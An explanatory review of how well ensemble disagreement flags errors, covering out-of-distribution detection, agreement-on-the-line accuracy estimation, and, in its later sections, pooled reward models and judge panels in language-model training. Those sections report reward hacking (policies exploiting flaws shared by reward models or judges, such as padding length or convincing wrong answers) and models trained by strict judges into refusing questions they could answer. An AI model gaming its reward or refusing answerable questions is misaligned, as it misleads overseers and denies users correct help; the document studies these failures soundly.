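A company that sorts documents with several models may accept the answers on which they agree and send the rest to a person. This relies on the models disagreeing more on inputs they are likely to get wrong. Researchers have tested whether disagreement can be used to flag single inputs and to estimate how often a model is wrong across a set of unlabelled inputs.

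### Scoring disagreement on one input

The usual score separates disagreement from the members' own uncertainty, as Abe and colleagues did, but it measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the probability of category i. Entropy is one bit when two categories get half the probability each. The score is

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

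The name comes from information theory. The score measures how much we learn about a prediction from knowing which member made it. The table shows the probability that each of two networks gives to "cat" when choosing between "cat" and "dog", with the scores in bits.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and agreeing | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
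| Confident and opposed | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Both unsure | 60% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The two unsure networks predict different animals but score close to zero because neither is confident. The two networks that agree score zero whether the picture shows a cat or a toaster.

### Detecting foreign images

When an image belongs to none of a classifier's categories, any category it picks is wrong. Uncertainty scores are often tested on how well they detect such foreign images. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks on 200 ImageNet categories and tested them on nine collections of foreign images, including nature photographs, textures, frames from colonoscopy videos and random noise. The table shows how often a random foreign image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar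 one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Score | All nine collections | Nature photographs | Categories similar to the familiar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 86.0% | 89.6% | 78.2% |
| Mutual information of five networks | 83.5% | 82.0% | 77.9% |
| Average entropy of five networks | 88.1% | 91.7% | 79.8% |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 88.2% | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Average energy of five networks | 90.2% | 92.4% | 77.6% |

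Mutual information requires five networks, yet it detects foreign images less well than the entropy of one. The ensemble is still useful, because the average entropy of its members works better than the entropy of a single network. Xia and Bouganis explain that each network misses some foreign images, and averaging helps because the networks miss different ones. Averaging a score that works better on a single network should therefore improve detection, and in most cases it did. Energy, which is computed from a network's raw outputs before they are converted to probabilities, was the best score overall, though not for categories similar to the familiar ones.

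Mutual information detects foreign images poorly because networks are usually unsure about them, and unsure networks can't disagree much, as the last row of the cat-and-dog table shows. When Xia and Bouganis compared images with the same average entropy, mutual information was about the same for familiar and foreign ones, consistent with what Abe and colleagues found on shifted images. The clearest exception was a set of foreign images chosen because a similar network had classified them confidently. Mutual information was the best score on that set. Disagreement may therefore be most useful for detecting inputs that make single models overconfident.

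### Larger members disagree less

Measured disagreement also depends on what counts as a member. Suppose four networks give "cat" probabilities of 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%. Their mutual information is 0.53 bits. If we then average them in pairs and treat each pair as one member, there are three possible pairings. In two of them, each pair contains one network of each kind, so both pairs average 50% and their mutual information is zero. In the third, it is still 0.53 bits. The average over the three pairings is 0.18 bits, a third of the original, because the measure no longer counts disagreement within pairs.

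*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) showed this effect with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Kirsch divided them in seven ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12, and used photographs of house numbers as the out-of-distribution images. As the groups grew, their mutual information on these photographs shrank towards zero and became worse at distinguishing the photographs from CIFAR-10 images. The loss was modest, but Kirsch notes that it is as large as the usual advantage of the best methods over simple confidence scores.

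Larger groups also meant fewer groups in this experiment, and a score based on two groups is noisier than one based on 24, which may explain some of the loss in detection. That noise does not explain why disagreement shrank, because it also shrank in a small simulation that always compared ten groups and varied only their size, from one network to 64. Disagreement fell even in the gaps between training points, where the networks had no data.

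Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may act like a group, since its layers average over many internal units. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, wider members disagreed less, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Yet detection of the clothing improved slightly. Detection depends on whether unfamiliar images get higher disagreement scores than familiar ones, and that can remain true when all the scores shrink. But if a company sets a fixed threshold for small networks and then replaces them with larger ones, the system may send far fewer inputs to a person, even though the inputs are no more familiar.

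Some of the missing disagreement can be recovered. Kirsch trained masks that select ten smaller networks from the weights of one wide network, and the smaller networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The recovered disagreement was of limited use, since the total entropy of the ten smaller networks was worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the original network.

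### Graph networks that learn the same function

Graph networks make predictions about connected things, such as the atoms in a molecule or the sensors on a road network. Each layer mixes information from a point's neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets and found that the members made nearly the same predictions.

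The benefit of an ensemble was measured by how much more probability it gave to the correct answers than a single network did. Earlier studies of images reported gains of about 20%. For graph networks, the gain was below 1% in classification and typically about 5% in regression, where the networks predict numbers. Most of the gain in regression came from a slightly more accurate average, and little came from better estimates of uncertainty.

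In tests by Vieira and colleagues, a distribution shift did not produce more useful disagreement among the networks in an ensemble. They trained networks on points whose neighbours have few links to each other and tested them on points whose neighbours have many. On a regression task, the share of variation the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, but its gain over a single network stayed below 3%. On a classification task, the gain stayed below 1%.

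The members computed almost the same function with different weights. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights of several members into one network, it generally performed worse than a single member, which would not happen if the weights were the same.

Their explanation is that graph networks tend to make similar predictions for neighbouring points. The energy of a set of predictions is the sum of squared differences between predictions at linked points. Suppose an unlabelled sensor lies between two labelled ones, and every member matches the two labels exactly. If a member's prediction for the middle sensor is d away from the midpoint of the labels, its energy is 2d² above the minimum. If the members' energy averages 0.02 above the minimum, d² averages 0.01, so the standard deviation of their predictions can't exceed 0.1. The general theorem limits disagreement across a whole graph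 in the same way, with a looser limit at points that are poorly connected to labelled ones.

This limit does not depend on the true speed at the middle sensor, so if an accident has stopped traffic there, the members still have to agree even though they can all be badly wrong.

### Spread that stops growing while error grows

Physicists use neural networks to predict the energy of a material from the positions of its atoms, because exact calculations are slow. They often treat the spread of an ensemble's predictions as an estimate of its error. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this estimate on carbon in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*. They built four kinds of ensemble with 100 members each, then squeezed and stretched simulated crystals of diamond, graphite and graphene, and compared the predicted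 energies with quantum-mechanical calculations.

On arrangements like those in the training data, the average spread was roughly as large as the average error. As the crystals moved away from those arrangements, the spread rose at first, but more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. All four kinds of ensemble behaved this way, and a more modern graph network behaved similarly in some cases. A small spread could therefore mean that a crystal was either close to the training data or extremely far from it.

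One possible cause of the ensemble's overconfidence is that the networks' internal units reach their maximum output on extreme inputs and stop responding to further changes. Kurniawan and colleagues found this saturation in very compressed graphene, but also in ordinary graphene, so it can't be the whole explanation. Switching off more units at random widened the spread of predictions and made the ensemble less overconfident, but with 80% of units switched off, the networks no longer learned the shape of the energy curve. They recommend checking directly whether an input resembles the training data, which does not rely on members disagreeing.

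Studies of other materials found related failures. *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles* (2021) used eight networks to predict forces on aluminium atoms. At a temperature absent from the training data, errors were about ten times the predicted uncertainty. Larger spread among the predictions still went with larger average error, so rescaling the uncertainty might help. Rescaling would not help with some of the silicon crystals studied in *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023), where the spread of 30 networks changed widely with the crystal's volume while the error stayed large and almost constant.

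The problem also occurs in image tasks where the answer is a number for each pixel. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles* (Yeo, Kar and colleagues, 2021), the networks predicted how a room would look under different lighting. When the researchers added more noise to the photographs, the predictions became visibly worse, but the ensemble's spread did not increase to match. Yeo and colleagues gave each network extra training on blurred and noisy pictures, teaching it to output an uncertainty equal to its actual error. After this training, the uncertainty tracked error much better, including on kinds of distortion left out of the extra training.

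### What training randomness does capture

The evidence for ensembles comes from a different kind of test. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, asked how much retraining a network would change its predictions. They separated the change due to randomness in training, such as the starting weights, from the change due to the particular sample of training data. An ordinary deep ensemble varies only the training randomness, so it would miss most of the uncertainty if the choice of data mattered more.

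They reweighted the training examples at random many times and trained a separate ensemble on each version. This let them measure both sources of change as mutual information. The table gives each quantity relative to the effect of training randomness. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Task | Effect of the data sample | Ordinary ensemble's score | Approximate share of the total captured |
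|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 | 88% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 | 0.92 | 71% |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.88 | 64% |
| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.84 | 51% |

Training randomness had a larger effect than the data sample in every task, and the ordinary ensemble ranked inputs almost perfectly by the size of that effect. The data sample mattered more for skin lesions, where the training set had only 900 images, than for any other task.

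These results are compatible with the failures on foreign images and squeezed crystals. Jain and Bates measured how much predictions vary between training runs, while the detection studies measured whether that variation is larger on inputs the networks get wrong or should not answer. An ensemble can measure the variation very well and still be a poor guide to which inputs those are. The theory behind the comparison also assumes that some setting of the network's weights describes the data correctly, so it leaves out errors that every training run makes. The main experiments used only familiar test data.

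### When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

A disagreement score that is unreliable for single inputs may still be informative when averaged over thousands. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images could disagree on no images, if they always give the same wrong answers, or on as many as 20%, if they are never wrong on the same image. In practice, they often disagree on close to 10%, which is about the same as each network's error rate.

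Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that pairs of networks of the same design, trained on the same images, disagreed with each other about as often as they made errors. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. With a second network and enough unlabelled images, one could have estimated the error to within about three percentage points.

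This works if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that the networks' vote shares match the true label frequencies. For example, if we train the same network many times, 80% of the networks might call certain images "cat" and 20% might call them "dog". Two networks picked at random disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of all images with this split show cats and 20% show dogs. A random network is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The disagreement and error rates are also equal for every other split of the votes, and therefore for the whole dataset.

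If a shift breaks calibration, the disagreement rate no longer equals the error rate. Suppose the networks still split 80 to 20 in favor of "cat", but only half of the images show cats. They still disagree 32% of the time, while the error rate rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50%. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a suitable measure of calibration error. But measuring calibration on the new images requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly.

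Another test covered shifts between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error on most shifts. It did not match when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. Without labels, a user could not have told on which shifts disagreement was a reliable guide to error.

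### Agreement-on-the-line

A more accurate method uses many networks and the straight-line pattern from the image experiments, in which accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on shifted ones. Drawing that line normally requires labels for the shifted images. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted how often pairs of networks agree on shifted images against how often they agree on familiar ones. Where the accuracies lie on a straight line, the agreements do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a user can draw the agreement line and use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted images.

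Suppose networks A, B and C are right on 95%, 92% and 88% of familiar images. The method first converts every percentage to a position on a bell curve, which makes the lines straighter. For example, 93% becomes 1.48, because 93% of the area under a standard bell curve lies to the left of 1.48.

| Pair | Agreement on familiar images | Agreement on shifted images | Converted values |
|---|---|---|---|
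| A and B | 93% | 83.7% | 1.48 and 0.98 |
| A and C | 89% | 78.3% | 1.23 and 0.78 |
| B and C | 87% | 75.8% | 1.13 and 0.70 |

The best straight line through the three pairs of converted values is

shifted value = 0.81 × familiar value − 0.21

Network A's accuracy of 95% on familiar images converts to 1.64, so its shifted value is 0.81 × 1.64 − 0.21 = 1.12, which converts back to 87%. The same steps give 82% for B and 77% for C. For A and C, the line gives an average error of about 18%. Using their disagreement rate on the shifted images as the estimate would have given 21.7%.

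A refined version also uses each pair's own agreement on the shifted images, which matters when pairs lie slightly off the line. It estimates the average converted accuracy of two networks as

converted shifted agreement + slope × (average converted familiar accuracy − converted familiar agreement)

For A and B this is 0.98 + 0.81 × (1.52 − 1.48), or about 1.01. Three networks form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Larger sets of networks give more equations than unknowns, and the method solves these by least squares.

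Baek and colleagues tested the refined version on at least 50 networks for each shift, and usually more than 150. In the table, fit is R², which is 1 when all pairs lie exactly on the line. The last three columns give the average error of the estimated accuracy in percentage points. On most of these shifts, the confidence method was the best alternative they tested.

| Shift | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Fit, agreement | Agreement line | Confidence method | Plain disagreement |
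|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, re-collected | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2, re-collected | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2, re-collected | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
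| Wildlife cameras | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

The method fails on the last two shifts, where networks with the same accuracy on familiar images can have very different accuracy on new ones. Agreement between the networks also scatters on these shifts, so a user can detect the problem without any labels, which few methods for estimating accuracy allow.

The accuracy estimates can be wrong even when the line fits well. On CIFAR-10.2, the pairs lie almost perfectly on a line, but its slope differs measurably from that of the accuracy line, and the estimates are off by about four points. No theorem shows that the two lines must match. Baek and colleagues found that they match for neural networks but not for random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and other older classifiers. If a new kind of input made all the networks give the same wrong answers, agreement would stay high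 and the estimated accuracy would be too high. The outputs alone can't rule this out, for the same reason that scores can't reveal an error common to all judges.

Users may not need to train 150 networks, which takes a lot of compute. Baek and colleagues also fitted the line using copies of a single network saved at different stages of training. The average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2.

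### Agreement lines for pretrained models

Developers today rarely train a network from scratch and instead briefly adjust a large pretrained model for a task, which can leave the copies too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making copies of one model differ: random starting weights for the last layer, a different order of the training data, and a different random 10% of the data. The table shows the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the true score.

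| Shift | Random last layer | Different order | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to corrupted photographs | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Reading questions, to Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reading questions, to Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Sentence pairs, to another collection | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Only the random last layer reliably made the two lines match. With the other two methods, copies agreed almost as often on shifted inputs as on familiar ones, so the accuracy estimated from the agreement line barely fell. Networks trained from scratch do not have this problem, because long training makes them differ more from one another, whatever the source of randomness.

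A user can also combine models with different pretraining. On question answering and text classification, such models followed matching lines for accuracy and agreement. Image models are harder because they may not share a common line when their pretraining differs. Earlier studies found that models pretrained on different image collections can be equally accurate on familiar inputs but differ in accuracy under a shift.

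The language models in the table, GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M, are tiny by current standards, and most tasks had a fixed set of labels or required the model to mark a passage of text. The results are therefore weak evidence about panels of large models that write free-form answers.

### What a deployer can infer

If a question has a single right answer and two models answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate on such questions is at least half their disagreement rate. If two models that used to disagree on 6% of items now disagree on 30%, their average error rate on the new items is at least 15%, however unusual those items are. This bound holds even if the models are poorly calibrated or their errors are correlated.

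Agreement gives no such limit in the other direction, because two models that never disagree could be right every time or wrong every time. An agreement line can provide an estimate, which is more reliable when the pairs lie close to the line and the models are neural networks that differ in a way already shown to work. A small labelled sample of the new inputs can then show whether the estimate is roughly right.

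To flag single inputs, a deployer should compare mutual information with one model's confidence before paying to run several models, and set the threshold again whenever the models change. Checking some of the items on which the models agree also helps. Suppose two models process 1,000 documents, disagree on 100 and give the same wrong answer on 60 of the other 900. Reviewing only the 100 disputed documents would miss all 60 of those errors. A random sample of 100 undisputed documents would contain about seven of them, enough to estimate that 3% to 14% of the answers the models agree on are wrong.

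## Experiments that optimize against pooled reward models

Optimizing a language model against a reward model itself produces unfamiliar inputs, whereas researchers chose the unfamiliar inputs in the image experiments. The reward model scores ordinary answers roughly correctly, but a search for high scores also turns up answers it overrates, and a harder search finds more of them.

Suppose 1% of a language model's answers to a prompt have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above every sound answer. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers gets a flawed one 63% of the time, because one flawed answer among them is enough. The table compares using this reward model with using the minimum score from five equally unreliable ones. Under the minimum, a bad answer ranks above the sound ones only if all five models score it too high.

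| Scorer | One random answer | Best of 16 | Best of 100 | Best of 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1% | 15% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Minimum of five that all overrate the same 0.1% of answers | 0.1% | 1.6% | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| Minimum of five with independent flaws | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | about 1 in 800,000 |

Pooling reward models removes the flaws they don't share, but only delays the effect of shared flaws. Researchers call it overoptimization when the reward score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

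### Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n selection returns the highest-scoring of n answers and leaves the language model unchanged, so the model could have written the selected answer anyway. Researchers measure how far the selected answers drift from its usual ones by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable selection has made each one. For best-of-n it is

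log n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be the share of possible answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n random answers, u has density n·u^(n−1), and log u averages −1/n. The drift is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)), which is log n − (n − 1)/n if no two answers tie. It is 1.8 for the best of 16 and only 8.4 for the best of 12,500.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. After thousands of such steps, it can write answers that it would almost never have written at the start. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drift, so that the quantity to maximize is

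R(q, a) − β log(π(a | q)/π₀(a | q))

Here R(q, a) is the score of answer a to prompt q, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to that answer. If training makes an answer ten times as probable, the penalty is 2.3β, which is 0.02 at β = 0.01 and 0.46 at β = 0.2. The penalty discourages all drift from the starting model, even towards better answers, so the trained model can improve more with a scorer that works at a smaller β.

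### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and paying people to grade them all would cost too much. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a method that uses a large "gold" reward model in place of human graders. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learn from those labels. The gold model then grades answers that were optimized against the smaller models.

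Coste and colleagues used this method in the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in language models. Their gold scorer had 7 billion parameters, and most of the reward models they pooled had 44 million. The five members of a pool learned from the same data and differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the training examples. They compared the mean of the members' scores, R̄, with two more conservative rules. One takes the minimum score, which they call the worst case. The other subtracts a variance penalty from the mean, giving R̄ − λ × (average of (R_i − R̄)²), where R_i is the score from member i.

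People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so Coste and colleagues repeated all their experiments after randomly flipping 25% of the gold scorer's labels. The table shows their results for best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt.

| | Correct labels | 25% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score over a single reward model | up to about 30% | up to about 75% |
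| Overoptimization with the mean | no | yes |
| Overoptimization with the worst case or variance penalty | no | no |

The percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. The shape of the curves is better evidence. With flipped labels, the gold score eventually fell under continued search for the highest mean, but not under the two conservative rules.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a drift penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which prevented much of the improvement in quality.

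The variance penalty helped by limiting how far the language model moved towards answers that some members of the pool rated much higher than others did. With flipped labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5 times when the language model trained against the mean, but only about 20% when it trained against the penalized score. Pools of four and five reward models did about equally well. The conservative rules still helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the language model.

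### Members that share a pretrained model

All five models in such a pool started as copies of one pretrained language model, and an earlier experiment had already cast doubt on pools like this. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tried to reduce the number of human labels needed by asking people only about the pairs of summaries on which an ensemble disagreed most. They trained each reward model in the ensemble from the same pretrained model, with a new random last layer and a random half of the data. They then selected the pair with the most disagreement from every 16 random pairs, until they had 4,096 pairs. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

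To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a reward model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the exact probability of each label. The ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation with its actual error of only 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so it explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so the weakness was specific to the disagreement. Gleave and Irving suspected that copies of one pretrained model are too similar to disagree where they are wrong. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had found that a similar method helped on most of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks they tried, which didn't involve a pretrained language model.

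Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion by pretraining the same network five times from different random seeds, then fine-tuning each version five times on human preferences. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, with up to 3 billion parameters. The models performed almost equally well on familiar data. The largest ones agreed with people on 71.4% of held-out pairs of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models.

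Optimization revealed differences between the reward models. When two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models that shared pretraining with the model that made the choice scored the chosen answers higher than other reward models did, which means that models with the same pretraining overrated many of the same answers. During reinforcement learning on summarization, agreement between the reward models fell, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak.

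A pool should therefore benefit from members with different pretraining. The table shows how often the best-of-n summary selected using the 3-billion-parameter reward models beat one from the starting model. The pools used the mean of five scores.

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |
| Five models with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning | 87.3% |
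| Average single model | 85.3% |

Pooling reward models with different pretraining removed about a third of the single model's losses, while pooling models that differed only in fine-tuning removed about a seventh. A larger reward model trained on the same human preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the pools' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those preferences, to compare the answers. PaLM 2 also rated the pools above single models, but after reinforcement learning it found more cases in which further drift made the answers worse, so an evaluator trained on the same data as the reward models can miss part of the damage.

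### Failures that every member rewarded

Win rates don't show what the optimized answers look like. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the answers with the human preference data and found several large changes that even pools with different pretraining had not prevented:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful gave about 50% of its answers in list form. In the preference data the figure was about 8%, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
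- A model trained to summarize Reddit posts doubled the length of its summaries. People had preferred slightly longer ones, but nothing like that long.
- The same model copied more. The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post also doubled.
- A model trained to write factually accurate news summaries made them shorter and left out numbers, which gives a summary fewer ways to be wrong.

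An invented example shows why neither the minimum nor a variance penalty prevents this. Suppose each of five reward models adds a fixed amount to its score for every extra unit of a feature such as length. The table shows how the pooled score changes as the feature increases, with λ = 0.5.

| Amounts added per unit | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | keeps rising | falls at once | rises until 2.6 units |
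| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | keeps rising | keeps rising | rises until 50 units |

The conservative rules stop the drift early when only some members reward the feature, but when all of them do, the minimum score keeps rising and the variance penalty takes effect far too late. Every member learns to reward length from human preferences for slightly longer summaries. The data doesn't show when a summary becomes too long, because people never saw summaries of twice the length.

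### Why the two papers reached different verdicts

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative pooling "practically eliminates" overoptimization for best-of-n, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that pooling reduces overoptimization but does not eliminate it. Both found that pools beat the average single reward model. Their conclusions differ mainly because the two experiments could contain and detect different errors.

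Random label flips don't favour any particular kind of answer, so what a reward model learns from them depends largely on chance. Its errors are therefore more likely to differ from those of the other members, as in the upper row of the invented case. Human preferences contain consistent tendencies, which every member learns and extends too far, as in the lower row. Coste and colleagues' experiment also treats the gold scorer's ratings as the truth, so if the gold scorer overrates lists and the smaller models learn to do the same, the experiment records no error.

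The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. Coste and colleagues also saw overoptimization under every pooling rule when they used reinforcement learning without a drift penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues trained at each penalty strength until the score had roughly stopped improving, which allows more time for optimization to exploit a flaw the pooled models share.

The studies also differed on the best pooling rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and that the minimum was generally worse. More cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on summaries. Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on grade-school mathematics and also found no rule that detectably beat the mean. Cautious rules seem to help when the pool's members are noisy and err independently.

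### Cheaper pools

Five full reward models need about five times the memory of one. To reduce this, *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used one large network with three small output layers, or heads. The shared network turns an answer into a list of numbers, each head computes its own weighted sum of them, and the lowest sum is the reward. In reinforcement learning with a gold scorer of 6.7 billion parameters, this did about as well as taking the minimum score from three separate reward models of 1.3 billion parameters each. It also needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

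Sharing a trunk limits how much the heads can disagree. If the trunk produces nearly the same numbers for a padded answer as for a thorough one, every head will give the two answers nearly the same score. The experiment compared the heads with three separate models that also shared their pretraining, so it does not show that heads can replace the more varied pools that did best in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

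Ramé and colleagues (2024) proposed averaging the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into a single network. *PIRA* (2025) says this method gives smoother rewards and more stable behaviour under distribution shift. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than one reward model, but it gives only one score, which rules out taking the minimum of several scores or penalizing their spread. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the work on weight averaging and other low-compute variants covered only members with the same pretraining.

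### Language-model judges as the reward

Those early experiments pooled small reward models that are now mainly of historical interest. Developers can now use a panel of capable language models from several companies as judges during training. Such a panel has the varied pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues recommended, but recent experiments show that its members still share errors that training can exploit.

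Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics with their own verdicts as the reward and most of their reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Models from other families also accepted many of the wrong answers. A strict ensemble of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges still accepted 55% of them, and using the ensemble as the reward did not solve the problem. The gap between accepted and correct answers can't exceed the model's error rate, which was 80% here, so a model that is usually right has less room for this failure.

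Judges can also do harm by rejecting right answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". Under a lenient judge, the models learned to answer every question, including those they got wrong. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter, until the judges accepted only 35% of the answers the models gave before training.

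This strictness taught Llama to refuse questions it could answer. Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. One judge rejected eleven of those answers. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right, but the cut-off was above 98%. After training, on questions outside the training set, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it still got 94% of the refused capitals right.

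They then replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five judges from different developers, again set to accept 35% of answers. The table shows the share of former-state capitals that each model knew before training but refused to give afterward.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One strict judge | 82% | 98% |
| Majority of five strict judges | 85% | 95% |
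| Answer key with random rejections added | 19% | 50% |
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Majority of the model's own earlier answers | 9% | 11% |

The panel graded answers more accurately than its members did. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 96% of the time for Qwen's answers and 90% for Llama's, while single judges reached at most 94% and 87%. But when used as a reward, the panel did about as much damage as one judge, because the judges rejected mostly the same right answers. Among four of the judges, when one rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the judge. So better accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not guarantee a better reward.

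Yue and Vance confirmed that the twelve verdicts caused the refusals by copying one judge's rejections and changing only those. With none of the twelve rejected, Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals it had known, compared with 97% when all twelve were rejected. Taking the lowest of several scores would not help, because any single judge could then reject a right answer.

A less strict panel might do better. When Yue and Vance relaxed the voting rule until the panel accepted as many wrong answers as moderately strict single judges did, it rejected two of the twelve answers from Qwen and four from Llama. The single judges rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance did not train a model on this version, so its effect is unknown.

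The last row of the table comes from a pool without any judges. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the model itself. If at least 20 agreed, that answer earned the reward, and otherwise only "I don't know" did. On new questions, models trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained with the answer key. On one dataset, Qwen scored 3.4 points lower than it did with the answer key, because many answers on which 20 samples agreed were wrong. Raising the threshold to 27 fixed this, but finding the right threshold requires some labelled questions. The method teaches a model when to answer but does not correct wrong answers on which the samples agree.

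### Panels that share a rubric

For open-ended answers, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on medical and science questions using one judge's scores as the reward, and held out a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the results. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. Requiring all three to reject a criterion makes this a cautious estimate of the training judge's errors.

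The share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Such judges might therefore share many errors when pooled, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not train against a pool.

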